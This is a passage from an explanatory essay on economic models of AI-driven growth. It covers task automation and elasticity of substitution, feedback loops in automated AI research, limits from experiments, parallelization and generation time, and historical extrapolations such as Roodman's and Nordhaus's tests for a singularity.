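| Elasticity | Unlimited software | Unlimited cognitive work, nobody moves | Unlimited cognitive work, everyone moves |
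|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | +66% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | +78% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | +125% |
| 0.75 | +6% | +238% | +406% |

The published version of Jones's essay on AI and growth includes a similar calculation, in which GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced half of all inputs, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2 if no workers move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. If they all moved, the gain would be 138% (own arithmetic).

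These are all level effects, and they leave out any effect of better software on research or on the automation of other tasks. The example shows that abundant software alone would not produce explosive growth, but AI companies are trying to automate much more than software.

Computers offer some historical support for a low elasticity. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that desktop computers have 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet people are not 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide which calculation to run. Computers' share of private business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3%. Computer prices fell faster than use grew, as one would expect if computing and other inputs are complements.

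### More ideas, more automation

In the forward model, a fixed share of output pays for research, which increases a stock of ideas, Q:

(dQ/dt) / Q = q × R / Q³

R is research spending and q is a constant. The returns to research are one third, close to the estimate by Bloom and colleagues. Research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automation makes both goods and ideas cheaper to produce.

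In the model, new ideas help machines much more than people. A 1% increase in Q makes people 0.5% more productive and, in the scenario based on past trends, makes machines 4.1% more productive. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5% by introspection, to fit the low figure they found for the past.

Machines are also much better at some tasks than at others, and their advantage falls steeply towards the hardest ones. A parameter μ, set to 3.46, measures how steeply. If capital's share of income is stable, the fraction of remaining tasks that firms automate each year is roughly

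x = (m + g) / μ

where m is how much faster machines improve than people, and g is the growth of income per person. Growth raises wages, which makes it worthwhile to automate harder tasks. With m at 3.6% and g at 2%, x is 1.6%, close to the historical rate (own arithmetic).

Automation adds x/(1 − σ) to the growth of income per person, as in the earlier task model. Growth in people's own productivity adds another 0.5 percentage points, and other productivity can also change. Faster growth funds more research, which improves machines and speeds up automation.

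Weak links delay the explosion because each round of this feedback is small. At an elasticity of 0.3, firms would have to automate 17% of the remaining tasks each year, ten times the historical rate, to reach 30% growth. Machines would have to improve about 36 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6 (own arithmetic).

#### What happens to the last tasks

Jones and Tonetti simulate three possibilities for the hardest tasks:

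- People keep 3% of tasks forever. Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.
- The human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. This is the baseline.
- Machines take over every task by some date. The economy then resembles an AK model with improving machines, and growth explodes.

Growth could be explosive for a period even if humans always have to do some tasks. With the 2023 figures, automating everything except the last 3% would raise income per person about 18-fold. Growth would average more than 30% a year if this took less than 11 years (own arithmetic).

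### Two scenarios

Jones and Tonetti run the model once with the productivity gap for private business and once with the gap for the computer sector. In slides from May 2026, Jones calls the second scenario "Moore's Law everywhere", after the trend towards ever more transistors on a chip. The table gives the March results, with those from the May slides in brackets.

| | Continuing the past | Moore's Law everywhere |
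|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Remaining tasks automated per year, at first | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% (2.0%) | 4.2% (4.7%) |
| Growth in 2030 | slightly above 2% | 6.1% (7.3%) |
| Growth in 2040 | slightly above 2% | 9.6% (13.0%) |
| Income in 2040, compared with the initial trend | 3% higher (4%) | 2.4 times (3.2 times) |
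| Income in 2060, compared with the initial trend | 13% higher (15%) | infinite, unless people keep some tasks |

If past patterns continue, the three possibilities for the last tasks look the same for about 75 years. Part of the modest acceleration may not come from AI, because the model includes an unexplained drag on productivity of 0.6% a year that gradually disappears. Its disappearance alone could eventually raise growth from 2% to 2.6% (own arithmetic).

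The faster scenario does become explosive in Erdil and Besiroglu's sense, at least for one country. Growth passes 30% around 2053 in the March version and around 2048 in the May version (own estimate, from extending the path between the published figures).

Those dates assume that the break with the past happened in 2020, but American income per person did not start growing by more than 4% a year then. If the break came in 2026 instead, growth would reach 13% in 2046 and 30% around 2054.

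On the other hand, the scenario is milder than its name suggests. Jones and Tonetti apply the computer sector's gap between machines and people to the whole economy, but not the sector's full productivity growth of 12.8% a year. They attribute up to 9 percentage points of that growth to improvements in people and other causes, such as better products, and leave most of this contribution out of the simulation.

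#### Does the slower scenario explode?

Whether growth explodes in the baseline depends on a measure of increasing returns:

Φ = (1/3) × (0.5 + θ × s / (1 − s))

Here θ is the percentage by which machines improve when ideas grow by 1%, and s is capital's long-run share of income. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at Φ × n / (1 − Φ) if Φ is below 1, where n is the population growth rate, 1% a year.

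Jones and Tonetti calculate a Φ of 0.95 for the slower scenario, which gives long-run growth of 19% a year. The economy takes a very long time to reach this rate, which is well below the threshold for explosive growth. The rate is also very sensitive to Φ, since a value of 0.90 would give 9% and 0.97 would give 32% (own arithmetic).

Jones and Tonetti also appear to have made a calculation error. They use a capital share of 0.36, but their formula, s = 1/(μ × (1 − σ)), gives 0.41 with the parameters they list. Φ is then about 1.13, and growth would eventually explode even if past patterns continued (own arithmetic). By a simple approximation, income would become infinite in about 370 years, so the correction makes little difference this century.

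For the computer scenario, Φ is 2.06. The same approximation gives infinite income after about 23 years, but the full simulation gives it after about 40. So even when returns are far above the threshold, the tasks left to people hold growth down for decades.

### What determines the dates

Jones and Tonetti also show how Φ depends on the elasticity and the initial pace of automation:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x / (1 − σ)) / 3%

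At the historical pace of 1.7%, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 increases Φ from about 1.0 to 1.3. Raising the pace to 4% with the elasticity at 0.3 increases Φ to 2.1 (own arithmetic). In the January version, the elasticity was 0.5 and Φ was 1.4, but income took about 178 years to become infinite because growth started at only 1.4%.

Over the plausible range, the pace of automation therefore matters more than the elasticity. How soon growth accelerates depends partly on how steeply machines' abilities decline as tasks get harder, and whether the acceleration can continue depends on whether people still do any of the hardest tasks.

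All of these inputs are uncertain for an economy with advanced AI. The elasticity comes mostly from studies of capital and labour, whose estimates Jones and Tonetti treat as an upper limit. The pace of automation comes from ChatGPT's interpretation of history, and nobody can yet observe how hard the last tasks will be to automate.

### Would AI follow the old pattern?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that little in the model is specific to AI. He considers it a reasonable way to measure past automation but doubts it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy. His criticisms concern an earlier draft, but most still apply.

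The model assumes a single stock of ideas that improves machines across all tasks in fixed proportions. But companies would have strong reasons to direct research at the tasks that hold them back. Jones and Tonetti could answer that companies already had such incentives, so the historical pace of improvement reflects them. But the incentives would grow as the remaining tasks took up more of total spending, and the model doesn't let research shift in response.

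A single stock of ideas also means AI research can't speed up on its own. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* separates research sectors for this reason.

Coey also doubts that the parameters estimated from past data would stay the same. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise the returns to research. If those returns rose from a third to a half, Φ in the slower scenario would increase from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. But growth starting from 2% would still take more than a century to reach 30% (own arithmetic using the simple approximation), so higher returns to research alone do not overturn the slow result.

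The model can already partly represent the digital workers he proposes adding. Its machines can replace people completely on a task, and Jones and Tonetti treat a new way of doing a task as an improvement in machine productivity, so an AI worker would count as such an improvement. But the model has no technology that suddenly becomes good at many different tasks, including the hardest ones.

AI could also help people with tasks it can't do alone. The model assumes that workers improve by 0.5% a year at their remaining tasks. If AI tools raised that rate to 3%, an economy in which people kept 3% of tasks would eventually grow by 3% a year instead of 0.5%. Jones and Tonetti could count such help as automation of smaller tasks within a job, but then the 0.5% rate would apply only to what people do entirely without machines.

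#### Robots by 2030

The blogger Bayesian Investor disputes the pace more directly and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. The main reason is a forecast that robots will do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires.

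Jones and Tonetti's model would also predict explosive growth under that forecast. If the human share of tasks fell from about 18% in 2026 to 1% in 2036, firms would be automating a quarter of the remaining tasks each year, about fifteen times the historical average rate and six times the computer sector's. Income per person would then grow by around 50% a year, provided people built enough machines (own arithmetic). The disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon AI can do the remaining tasks, not about how automation affects growth.

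Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned between tasks. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of an effect. As evidence, Bayesian Investor cites a graph by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that AI can complete increasingly long tasks. This argument is a good reason not to treat 1.7% as a forecast. But applying the trend to physical work is an assumption, and robots that could do every job would still have to be built in large numbers.

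Bayesian Investor also says that the elasticity stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, but that is true only for human tasks. The elasticity would still matter for energy and similar limits, which the blogger expects to hold back growth after 2030.

In reply, Jones and Tonetti can point to how slowly earlier breakthroughs spread. Jones notes that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years since an American robot-car competition in 2005. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that we stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them, with higher pay, because they do more than read scans. Such examples make full automation of physical work by 2030 look unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against it happening by 2045, especially if a single system can learn many tasks at once.

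## Research sectors that improve one another

Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, so AI research can't speed up ahead of the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper that Tom Davidson and Basil Halperin wrote with Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, lets software, chips and other sectors advance at different speeds and improve one another. In its headline simulation, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years.

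### Two feedback loops

Research in each sector becomes harder as technology improves, as in other semi-endogenous models. Two feedback loops can offset this. In the technological loop, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve both software and chips. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and some of that output pays for more chips and research.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* calls growth explosive if its rate keeps rising, whether or not it reaches 30%. The rate keeps rising when the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains this condition with a table of feedback strengths (Halperin co-wrote both papers). Each entry gives the percentage by which yearly progress in one stock, such as software,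 increases when another, such as computing power, is 1% larger. The table's dominant eigenvalue measures how strongly the whole network amplifies an increase in all its stocks, and growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is above 1.

### A worked example with software and chips

A simple case needs no matrix algebra (own derivation). Let r_S and r_H be the returns to research in software and chips, and let m_S and m_H be the shares of research in each sector that AI does. Assume the number of human researchers is constant and the elasticity of substitution between human and AI work is 1.

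1. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Chips that are twice as good do the same for a given budget. The number of AI researchers therefore grows at g_S + g_H, the combined growth rate of the two technologies.
2. Research effort in software grows at m_S × (g_S + g_H), because AI does only part of the work.
3. That effort can sustain software growth of r_S × m_S × (g_S + g_H). For chips, the figure is r_H × m_H × (g_S + g_H).
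4. Adding the two gives (r_S × m_S + r_H × m_H) × (g_S + g_H). Progress accelerates if the first bracket is above 1, because the loop then sustains more growth than it started with.

The economic loop adds another term. If AI does a share x of the work in production and the additional output buys more chips, the condition becomes

r_S × m_S + r_H × m_H + x > 1

When x is 1, the economic loop alone reaches the threshold, which is the AK model again. Research in the rest of the economy adds a little more.

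The table uses a return of 4 for chips, an estimate from Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), and 0.32 for research in the rest of the economy (own calculations).

| Return to software research | Software research done by AI | Other research and production done by AI | Strength of all loops | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 100% | none | 1.2 | accelerates |
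| 0.8 | 100% | none | 0.8 | slows |
| 0.8 | 100% | 5% | 1.07 | accelerates |
| 0.5 | 100% | 5% | 0.77 | slows |
| 0.5 | 100% | 10% | 1.03 | accelerates |
| 1.2 | 50% | 5% | 0.87 | slows |

A small amount of automation elsewhere can therefore make progress accelerate when software research alone falls just short. That automation adds 0.27 in the third row, of which 0.20 comes from chip research and only 0.05 from production. If the return to chip research were 1 instead of 4, the total would be 0.92 and progress would slow.

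The example also assumes that an advance in either technology helps both kinds of research equally. If only half of each advance carried over to the other sector, the combined strength of the software and chip loops in the third row would fall from 1.0 to 0.86 (own arithmetic). That could easily happen, since a trick that lets a language model run on less compute may not help it design circuits.

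### Why it could take only six years

A strength of 1.07 exceeds the threshold of 1, but the singularity would still be several decades away (own estimate). Its timing depends on how far the strength exceeds 1 and how fast technology is improving at the start.

Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the algorithmic efficiency of AI already triples every year, so developers need a third as much computing as the year before to train a model of the same ability. The next table starts from that rate, assumes AI does all software research, and keeps computing power constant (own calculations). As before, λ measures how well researchers work in parallel.

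| Return to software research | Years to a singularity, λ = 1 | Years to a singularity, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | never | never |
| 1.05 | 19 | 38 |
| 1.2 | 5.5 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

A wait of six years is therefore unsurprising for a return moderately above 1. With the same return and λ as in the 5.5-year case, a technology that starts out improving by 3% a year would need about 200 years. The six-year wait is short mainly because initial improvement is fast, and only secondarily because of the feedback.

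The calculation leaves out some things that would shorten the wait. Replacing a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers would probably speed up progress at once, and chips would continue to improve. If computing per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, a wait of 5.5 years would shrink to about three.

### Returns estimated from a short record

Everything so far depends on whether the return to software research is above or below 1, and the evidence doesn't settle it. Forethought lists estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These figures measure reductions in the computing needed for the same task. They leave out improvements that let AI do new things, which would raise the return, and shortages of computing for experiments, which would lower it. After adjusting for both, one analysis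 that Forethought cites gives 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Another gives a range of 0.5 to 2.

Forethought concludes that software alone has about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration. That estimate fairly reflects a range centred near the threshold, but it also means that this one number could make the simulation's result wrong.

The case for chips looks stronger. Forethought starts with a return of about 5 for all research inputs and lowers it to 3 because people provide perhaps 60% of those inputs. It then doubles the return to 6 because better chips also allow more capable models to be trained, and cuts it to 4 because the easiest improvements come first. Experts think today's chip technology is approaching its limits, which would lower the return further. Forethought puts the chance that chip research alone could sustain acceleration at 65%, and the chance that software and chip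 research together could do so at 75%.

If AI and robots also built the chips, the chance would rise to 90%. All these figures leave out regulation and other human obstacles. Forethought calls the note rough. The note also draws on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, so it is not an independent check on their later paper.

### Tasks that only people can do

The elasticity of 1 in the worked example may be too high, because research tasks could be complements. Suppose AI does 90% of software research tasks, people do the rest, and the elasticity is 0.5. Even unlimited AI would then raise research effort only a hundredfold, by the earlier task formula. With a return of 1.2, software would eventually become about 250 times better than it otherwise would have been. The acceleration would end after that gain, which equals only about five years of progress at the recent rate (own arithmetic).

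*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* reports that bottlenecks don't overturn its result if automation advances fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) contains a condition that shows what "fast enough" requires. If a 1% improvement in AI reduces the share of human-only tasks by μ per cent, the feedback can sustain acceleration only if

r × μ / (1 − σ) > 1

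With a return of 1.2 and an elasticity of 0.5, every doubling of AI technology has to remove at least a quarter of the remaining human tasks, or a third at an elasticity of 0.3 (own arithmetic). If the share of tasks done by people falls more slowly, their work takes up more and more of the cost of research and eventually determines how fast it proceeds.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also separates two kinds of progress that many models treat as one. More capable AI raises the limit on what automated research can achieve, while efficiency gains let the same chips run more AI researchers. Without efficiency gains, a fixed supply of chips would run a constant number of AI researchers, even if they became more capable, and progress would slow as it does with a constant number of human researchers.

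Parts of the software can also become bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system with two necessary processes whose compute use adds up. If each uses half the compute and AI can improve only one, then cutting that one's compute use to zero only doubles overall efficiency (own arithmetic). They call the result a growth spurt. Such spurts are most likely where AI can easily check its own work, as when it makes code run faster.

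### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the technological loop for AI software with three numbers.

1. The return to research is 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
2. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7 (the mathematical constant e).
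3. Each additional point on the index raises research productivity by some percentage, which nobody has measured well.

The strength of the loop is the product of the three numbers, so the third has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point, for the loop to sustain itself. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from the older model to the newer one would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15%.

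To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When the older model came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be (own arithmetic).

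The fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would cut the loop's strength to 0.28. Engineers would have had to become about 12 times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold (own arithmetic).

A feedback loop below the threshold can still increase progress substantially. At a strength of 0.56, any growth in other inputs, such as chips or staff, eventually produces 1/(1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3 times as much progress as it would without feedback (own derivation).

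#### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The first of the three numbers is less certain than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress in large language models ranging from about three to ten times a year. They also mention that the computing needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The table shows how the threshold changes if research effort still triples each year (own calculations).

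| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point | Strength of the loop at 9% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.85 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% | 0.6 |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% | 0.6 |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 |

If progress were tenfold a year, the loop would already be self-sustaining. Faster growth in research effort lowers the return and raises the threshold. According to OpenAI, the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. If that use makes up 5% of research spending and progress remained threefold a year, the return falls to about 0.7 and the threshold rises to 21% (own arithmetic).

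The 9% is an average over 16 points, whereas acceleration depends on the latest ones. If half of the fourfold gain, a doubling, came with the last four points, the current figure would be 17% or more, above the threshold (own illustration). Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

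#### Better judgement about experiments

The calibration includes only the gains from AI getting more research work out of each unit of computing. AI could also choose better experiments, an ability researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (2026) compares the taste of AI systems with that of human experts and estimates that taste doubles with every 4.6 points on the index.

If a doubling of taste means twice as much progress per experiment, each point adds about 15% times the share of research spending that goes to AI-directed experiments. Added to the existing 9%, this would take the loop past the threshold once that share exceeded about 40% (own arithmetic). Experiments are expensive enough to make this possible. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs, but people still direct many of the experiments.

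*TasteVal* also puts its estimate into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. Improving taste alone then leads to a singularity in 88% of simulations, compared with 51% under one of the project's sets of assumptions, in which taste doubles about every eight points. A test of taste is very different from the work of a laboratory, so the 88% is better evidence of how sensitive the forecast is to this estimate than of how likely a singularity is.

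### Experiments need computers

AI researchers can multiply quickly, but they must share a limited number of chips for experiments. If experiments have a weight of one half in research and computing power is fixed, a return of 1 falls to 0.5 (own arithmetic). If experiments and researchers are complements, additional researchers eventually add almost nothing.

More efficient software could relax this limit by reducing the computing each experiment needs, but only if researchers can learn what they need from small models rather than full-scale tests. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow with the size of the final training run. They also say that the one attempt to estimate how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing was inconclusive.

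Training may set a separate limit. Researchers at MIT and elsewhere, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, find that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, 2.5 times a year compared with 1.5. In the extreme case, new algorithms would help only as long as developers kept adding computing power, and AI research on a fixed stock of chips would stall. The finding could also mean that companies looked for algorithms suited to large models because they expected to build them. If so, they could look for algorithms suited to smaller models once chips became scarce.

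Either limit makes the result depend more on building chips and data centres, which is slower than writing software. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Too many researchers at once

Even with unlimited chips, some research has to happen in sequence. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026), by Epoch AI's head of economics, gives the example of doubling a factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement before starting on the next.

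Standard growth models allow for some of this by setting λ below 1, but they still let progress become arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. Trammell instead caps useful research effort at the amount that current technology can coordinate.

Two things set the ceiling in AI research. First, some computations in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but don't finish any single one sooner. Second, researchers have to avoid duplicating work and learn from one another's results. AI systems can do this more easily because they can share code and experiment logs instantly. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a long way, but only once.

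The outcome afterwards depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises even more slowly, automation can speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell treats the length of the delay as an open empirical question and says there may be none. The earlier example, with a return of 1.2 and λ at 1, illustrates how long it could be (own calculations, assuming that the ceiling limits research from the start). If the ceiling rises by 1% for every 1% increase in AI researchers, the singularity arrives after 5.5 years. If it rises by 0.9%, the singularity takes about 14 years, and at 0.85%, about 55. Below 0.83%, it never happens. The timing is this sensitive because a return of 1.2 is only slightly above 1, the level it must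 exceed for a singularity.

Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and observing when additional agents stop helping. AI could also speed up research without adding researchers, for example if each system became more intelligent or if developers made AI teams more varied in their thinking than human ones.

### How long one round takes

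Each round of a feedback loop also takes time, which Ord (2026) calls the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Ord proves that a singularity is impossible unless the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Otherwise, as with a fixed construction lag, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount.

Ord illustrates the point with an example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, which makes computing speed infinite after four years. If a doubling can never take less than three months, speed instead rises 16-fold in 3.75 years (own arithmetic) and then keeps doubling every three months, which is extremely fast growth but not a singularity.

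Generation time also slows the earlier stages. In the example with a return of 1.2, software progress becomes ten times as fast after about five years if AI researchers can use each improvement immediately. It takes about eight years with a lag of three months and about 18 years with a lag of one year (own calculations).

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some rounds, such as rewriting the instructions and tools around an existing model, are short but improve only a small part of the system. Training a better model takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades to develop. Ord therefore finds it most plausible that growth accelerates while machines replace people and shorten each round, then continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally levels off. On this path, the "singularity within six years" would be a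 period of rapid acceleration that ends before anything becomes infinite.

### From AI progress to GDP

AI software can reach a singularity without output reaching one. Many of these models measure efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given number of chips can do. Ord calls the result a labour explosion, because it multiplies workers without making them more intelligent. Much recent progress came from training on problems whose answers a program can check, so even unlimited computing might not make AI good at other tasks.

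Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could become superhuman at optimising algorithms while progress in other work remained slow, perhaps for lack of suitable training data. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow system might discover learning methods that also help elsewhere.

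The gap could be wide. Suppose AI does 5% of the tasks in ordinary production, as in the headline simulation, and then becomes unlimited and free. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, output rises by about 11% once workers have moved to the remaining tasks. With an elasticity of 1, output has no upper limit, but a millionfold increase in AI labour only doubles it. For output to grow by 30% a year in this second case, AI labour would have to increase about 190-fold each year (own arithmetic, leaving out additional machines and buildings). In the example with a return of 1.2, that would happen only in the last 14 months before the singularity, after software had become about 12,000 times more efficient. Limits on experiments, coordination or generation time could each stop the acceleration before then.

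The economic loop can still work without visibly affecting GDP. Cunningham and colleagues point out that output in their model can also represent a single AI company's revenue. Better AI attracts customers and investors, and their money buys more chips. This is already happening at AI companies, but in a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten reported that AI had no effect on their own firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

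Explosive growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's sense would require AI to take over most work outside software, including physical work, and people to build the robots, power stations and factories for it. Fast progress in AI research could make this happen sooner by solving problems in robotics and chip design, but construction delays and the price of each AI worker would still affect how fast output grew.

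## Extrapolating beyond the observed range

World output has never grown by 30% in a year, so forecasts of explosive growth apply models to conditions nobody has observed. Davidson defends this partly by pointing out that growth has risen far beyond its previous range before.

### Ten thousand years of acceleration

In the data Davidson uses, annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson explains this acceleration by the feedback between food, people and ideas in farming societies. A small model shows how that feedback speeds up growth (own derivation, in the notation of the increasing-returns model).

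1. Land, W, is fixed, so Y = A × L^d × W^(1 − d).
2. More food supports more people, so the population, L, stays proportional to output.
3. Together, these make A proportional to Y^(1 − d).
4. Technology grows at a rate proportional to A^(−φ) × L^λ, which is now proportional to Y^(λ − φ × (1 − d)).

The growth rate of output is proportional to that of technology, so growth accelerates if the last exponent is positive. The exponent is positive when r + d is above 1, which is also Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for an economy with AI workers.

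The link between output and population broke around 1880 with the demographic transition, when birth rates fell as incomes rose. Davidson argues that capital and technology alone did not have increasing returns, so growth settled at a roughly constant rate. AI workers would restore the link and could multiply much faster than people, whose fastest sustained growth Erdil and Besiroglu put at about 3% a year.

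Erdil and Besiroglu credit the theory with explaining the early acceleration of growth (citing the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 work), the end of that acceleration when population growth slowed, and a ceiling on long-run growth close to the fastest rate of population growth. But economists knew these facts before they applied the theory to AI, so the facts are weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. The theory makes one forecast that nobody has yet been able to check. Davidson notes that, without advanced AI, growth should slow this century as the number of researchers grows more slowly.

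### Does the past point to 2047?

David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a curve to world output since 10,000 BCE. The curve reaches infinity by 2047 if extended. On such a curve, the growth rate equals a constant divided by the number of years left before output becomes infinite. The dates for 0.03% and 0.3% growth both give a constant of about 2, so the growth rate doubles whenever output quadruples (own arithmetic).

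With that constant, the curve implies growth of 1.4% in 1900, 9.5% in 2026 and more than 30% after about 2040. Actual growth was above the curve in the early twentieth century and is now only a third of the implied rate. Extrapolating from how long growth takes to rise tenfold is even less accurate. Growth took about 6,400 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and about 500 to reach 3%. If that time had kept shrinking by the same factor, growth would have become explosive by about 1950 (own arithmetic).

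The demographic transition can explain why this didn't happen. But it also means that the curve can't predict when explosive growth would start, because that depends on when AI workers become available and how much they cost. A commenter in the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* argues that slow periods tend to persist, so the recent decades of relative stagnation should push Roodman's date back by at least 20 to 40 years.

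The early data are also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Ben Garfinkel and Roodman on the debate over how reliable they are and how well a gradual acceleration fits them. If the figures for ancient economies are partly guesswork, most of the useful evidence comes from the last few centuries. A single large jump during the Industrial Revolution, followed by steady growth, might fit those centuries about as well as a gradual acceleration does.

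If the data are accurate, they are evidence about r. With an r of 0.32 and a λ of 1, the model above produces the historical acceleration only if land had a weight of about 16% in production. If land's weight was a third, which is plausible for a farming economy, r would have to be about 0.67 (own arithmetic). A value that high would support Erdil and Besiroglu's case, but ancient output data are a poor basis for correcting a modern estimate.

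#### Straight lines and institutions

Philippon's finding that productivity rises by a constant amount each year leads to a very different extrapolation. If American productivity now grows by 1% a year, the same gain in fifty years would be growth of only 0.7% (own arithmetic). For productivity alone to grow by 30% a year, the yearly gain would have to become thirty times as large. In Philippon's American data, the size of the gain has changed only once in 130 years.

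But nearly all of those 130 years came after the demographic transition, when higher output no longer led to more workers. Productivity growth in that period therefore cannot rule out acceleration once output can be used to add AI workers. Philippon's reading is stronger evidence against the view that growth will return to its old curve without AI workers.

Growth may depend more on institutions, such as secure property rights and limits on rulers, than on population. A larger workforce would then speed up growth only if those institutions also rewarded investment and invention. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this possibility should reduce confidence in their argument, but find the argument persuasive even if the theory explains history poorly. That is reasonable for the constant-returns model, which relies on the price of AI workers, not on a theory of the Industrial Revolution. The increasing-returns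 model depends more on history, because its r comes from a single country with unusually stable institutions.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked in American data for signs that might appear if the economy were approaching explosive growth. In his model, people and "information capital", such as computers and software, produce output together. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, information capital receives an increasing share of income as it improves. Because the economy can produce more information capital, growth then accelerates without limit.

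Nordhaus simulates an economy with a constant number of workers, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth is unremarkable for decades and explodes after about 70 years. He derives five tests from the model and adds a sixth for measurement errors.

| What Nordhaus tests | Sign of an approaching singularity | American data to about 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | above 1 | close to 1 | ambiguous |
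| Productivity growth | rising | 1% a year since 2000, well below its 1950s peak | negative |
| Capital's share of income | rising towards 100% | rising by about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | positive, but about a century away |
| Capital relative to output | rising ever faster | falling slowly | negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital | rising towards 100% | rising slowly | positive, but more than a century away |
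| Productivity growth outside information technology, where unmeasured gains would appear | rising | no broad rise | negative |

The forum discussion's summary of the tests in the published version, Nordhaus (2021), also lists cheaper capital goods and faster wage growth as signs of a singularity. Capital goods other than computers were getting cheaper only slowly, and wage growth was slowing.

Nordhaus defines the singularity as growth above 20% a year, which his simulated economy reaches when capital receives about 80% of income. He extends the trend in capital's share in a straight line and finds that it reaches this level in about 2100. Although the process accelerates, using a straight line makes little difference here. In an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, where capital's share starts at 40% and initially rises by half a point a year, growth passes 20% after about 80 years (own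 calculation).

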